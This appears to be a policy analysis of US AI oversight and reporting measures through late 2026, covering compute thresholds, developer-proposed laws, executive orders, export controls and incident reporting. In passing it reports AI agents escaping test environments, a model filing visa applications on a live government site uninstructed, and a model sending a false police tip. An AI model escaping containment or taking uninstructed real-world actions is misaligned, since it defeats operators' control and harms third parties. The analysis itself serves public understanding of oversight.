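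The threshold would now probably also cover the newest models from the leading developers. In September 2024, BIS considered virtually every model in use to be below it. By late 2026, leading models were associated with about 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. It is unclear how many models in total have passed 10^26, because developers often keep their training compute secret and the quarterly reports that would have given the government a count never began.

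OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. It favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gives to each actual next word or word fragment).

A model that always split its probability evenly among ten possibilities would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. According to Constantin, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It would reflect gains in training efficiency that a compute threshold misses. But nobody can measure it until training is under way, so it could not replace compute as the trigger for advance notice.

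### The developers' proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading developers called for limits on their own industry. Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The provisions closest to the old reporting duty would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, disclose serious incidents, and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators. BIS had wanted up to six months' notice of a training run, whereas Amodei's proposal would require an assessment when the run began.

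The rest of the plan goes much further than reporting. As Stanton describes it, government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access". Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors, and the law would also slow progress across the industry. Amodei rejects a general halt and would pair the rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that slower American development did not give China the lead.

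Anthropic's earlier proposal, a draft bill it had circulated in Congress in October, was milder. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised revisions after safety advocates objected.

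Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, published the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The essay is evidence that OpenAI wants shared limits, but it does not propose a reporting law. Any such agreement would still need someone to find out what each company was training.

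Leaders of other AI companies were less specific. VandeHei and Allen report that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. Congress had passed no law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal in September.

### The charge of regulatory capture

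David Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to shut out competitors. He argued that testing and paperwork are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would fall hard on companies making many small, specialised models. He had already attacked Anthropic's October draft for treating models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). That threshold is about a hundredth of the level of the leading models, and more start-ups would cross it each year as computing became cheaper.

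Amodei had answered the general charge in August, in a post that Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. He said that Anthropic tried to slow down frontier companies while favouring smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had supported exempted firms with low revenue or low training budgets, or applied only to the most capable models. Sacks's objection is strong against a threshold of 10^25 combined with compulsory audits, but much weaker against the old duty, which had a threshold ten times higher and only required firms to answer questionnaires.

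Some critics share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but reach the opposite conclusion about regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Congress can address concerns about their motives by writing the law without them.

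The dispute over where to set the threshold is harder to resolve. A high threshold protects start-ups but misses the small, efficient models that safety advocates also fear, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Lowering it would catch more of these models but would impose the costs that Sacks describes on small firms.

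## What the government could see after the duty ended

In August 2025 the federal government relied mainly on two standing voluntary agreements to test unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a year earlier. The administration thought officials could learn what they needed to know through this kind of cooperation. Over the next sixteen months it expanded the voluntary arrangements considerably. It also went beyond voluntary cooperation twice, when it restricted two released models in June 2026 and demanded incident reports that October. Meanwhile, states began to require disclosures.

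### State laws and the plan for a federal standard

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure the Biden order used. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months by default.

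The summaries give a government some information about models that a company has not released. But SB 53 does not require companies to give notice of a training run, and its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. The information goes to a state office, which may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to.

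Trump tried to displace such state laws with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the most burdensome ones. Within 90 days of that identification, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The administration was considering a new federal reporting duty less than a year after ending the earlier one, though mainly as a way to remove the states' versions.

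The plan was legally weak because a president cannot override state law by executive order alone, and the commission's powers come from statutes about wire and radio communications, which may not extend to how a company documents an AI model. In March 2026 the administration also turned to Congress with a National Policy Framework. The Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would cover transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. By early December neither route had displaced the state laws. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

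### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

At the federal level, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). This expanded CAISI's coverage to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The five included most of the leading American developers, but CAISI still depended on each company to offer it a model.

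Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

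The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model it was still developing was covered. It could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

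Many accounts, including *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (techyes and Klare, 2026), describe this as access before public release. Suppose that a company finishes training a model at the end of September, gives it to trusted partners on 1 November and releases it to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have access from 2 October. Under the common misreading, it would wait another 30 days, until 1 November, when the partners already had the model.

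Under the old proposal, if the company had planned the run early enough, BIS would have learned of it from the filing due on 15 January, more than eight months before 2 October. The 30 days are a maximum, with no minimum, so a company that offered the government a single day would still be within the framework. If a developer kept a model for its own use, there would be no planned release from which to count the days.

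The capability threshold avoids the compute threshold's main weakness, since it would cover an efficient model trained with little computation. But it cannot provide advance notice of a training run, and because it is classified, developers cannot check whether their models meet it. It also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would fall outside the order, although CAISI could test it under its separate agreements.

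The White House cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before the signing, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In May, Trump had cancelled an event with technology executives because he disliked the earlier text. "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of the American lead, he told reporters, according to Newsday. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out that the final order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

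Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum that addressed another part of the old duty, the protection of datacenters and model weights. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of datacenters and advanced AI. That work could include sharing information, but again only through cooperation.

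### The June export controls and the August framework

On 12 June, ten days after the order, BIS placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company had just released to the public, and Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity research. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the controls effectively required Anthropic to disable both models for all customers worldwide. Amazon had reportedly told officials how a user could get around the safeguards. The newsletter is a secondary source, but the Congressional Research Service also says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

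Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols and strengthen Fable 5's filters. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 returned only for some American organisations. During the same weeks, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and it released them to the public on 9 July.

The episode is strong evidence that the government could still act quickly against a model, but much weaker evidence that it could see what developers were doing. Officials apparently learned of the problem from another company after the model's release. The 2023 reporting duty might not have revealed the problem either, since developers had to report only the results of their own tests, and Anthropic may not have found this weakness.

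The voluntary framework was ready by early August, but the administration classified it. Coleman reports that White House officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to explain how it would work. The officials excluded open models, which anyone can download and modify, and encouraged companies to share covered models as close to public release as possible. If that is accurate, agencies may get less time than the order allows. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

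### The September accord

Over the summer several developers' AI agents escaped from their test environments, and details emerged only gradually. The administration responded with another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six companies signed the accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

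*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Outside audits could produce better information than a company's own account of its tests, which was all the old duty required. But an auditor ordinarily reports to the company that hired it, and a promise to hold audits does not by itself give officials the findings.

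The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration might also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to decide how the government should handle AI. Within days Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website without being told to. The task force then told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but gave no penalties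 or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

The legal basis for the demand is unclear. A task force cannot create a duty for private companies by issuing a statement. Section 705 of the DPA could have supplied the authority if the Commerce Department had used it to send companies a formal demand. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel documents only about conduct it is investigating. Companies had practical reasons to comply anyway, especially after June.

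*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, will build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and similar events, and that the President's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

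The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. These practices come closer to the training stage than any other federal measure since 2025. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition does not require harm to outsiders, so it is much broader than California's. The agencies also invite reports of near-misses and ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and analyse root causes.

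Hoefer points out that a company can report only what it has noticed, and that plaintiffs and regulators can learn from a candid report exactly what failed and when the company knew. Anthropic, for example, took until late September to detect a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. In mid-November the task force tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting by urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, not a news organisation, so its account needs confirmation. If it is right, the administration was by then encouraging reports that it had described in October as obligatory. The reporting channels were also unfinished. On 2 November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*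 (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information as future work.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Binding or voluntary | Trigger | Training or finished models | What is disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 duty | Binding | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for biology), or a large cluster | Training, including planned runs | Training plans, security, protection of weights, test results; location and power of clusters | BIS |
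| SB 53 (California) | Binding | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Mostly finished models, including those in internal use | Safety frameworks, model reports, risk summaries, serious incidents | The public and a state office |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding from January 2027 | Large developers, above $500 million in revenue | No advance notice of training | Safety frameworks, serious incidents | The public and the state |
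| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | A company's consent | Models ready for testing | Access to the model | CAISI |
| Order 14409 and the August framework | Voluntary | A classified cyber threshold | Models ready for testing, some still in development | Access to the model | The NSA and other agencies |
| June export controls | Binding | A BIS decision about two models | Released models | No regular disclosure | BIS enforced them |
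| September accord | Voluntary | Signature | Company-wide controls | Audit findings, with no known duty to give them to officials | Mainly company boards |
| October incident demand | Described as binding, without stated penalties | An incident | Either, once something has gone wrong | The incident and the remedy | Federal officials |

Only the 2023 duty required companies to tell the federal government about a training run before it began. No later measure requires owners of computing clusters to report them. But federal experts can now examine models directly at five companies.

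### De facto licensing or a gap in coverage

Conner calls the August framework a de facto licensing system. The events of June and July support that description better than the text of Executive Order 14409 does. BIS took a public model off the market, and Anthropic negotiated the terms of its return. OpenAI delayed a wider release because officials asked it to. A company preparing its next model has good reason to get the government's agreement first, even though no rule requires it.

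In some ways this is harsher than a formal licence, for which a company would normally know the criteria and be able to appeal. It is certainly more burdensome than the 2023 reporting duty, which gave officials no power to delay a release. The Trump administration had objected that reporting foreshadowed an onerous regime, but it forced a company to suspend its models when no reporting duty was in place.

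The disclaimer in section 3(c) offers companies less protection than it seems to, because it states only that section 3 does not authorise licensing. It does not stop BIS from using its separate export powers, and section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing authority. Still, the case for calling the system a licence rests on events from a few weeks in the summer of 2026, before the framework was complete. Officials delayed the two companies' public models only briefly, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the framework.

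Other critics think the arrangements are too weak. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The exclusion of open models is also a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release. The framework gives the government no routine way to learn about models that a company trains and uses only internally.

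These criticisms are compatible because a government can control releases without knowing what is being developed. The administration gained considerable informal control over a few large companies, but no regular information about what they or any other companies were planning to train. In June officials acted on a tip, whereas a licensing agency would normally collect that information before making decisions.

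The administration defends its approach as a way to protect the country without slowing the industry down. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance spoke in favour of working with companies over regulating them. In Executive Order 14409, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". The practical case for this approach is reasonable. The NSA can revise a classified benchmark as models improve without first inviting public comment, whereas BIS took comments for a month on its 2024 proposal. Secrecy also keeps foreign rivals from learning exactly which capabilities worry the government, and agencies can deal with an unexpected problem in days.

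This is a good defence of testing by capability but a less convincing reason to do without advance notice, because a quarterly email about planned training runs would not have stopped the NSA from updating its tests or BIS from acting quickly. Flexibility also makes the government dependent on good relations with a handful of companies. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and the two sides went to court, as Klare recounts. Anthropic still reported its own incidents to the government that October, but officials had no clear rule they could have used to require it.
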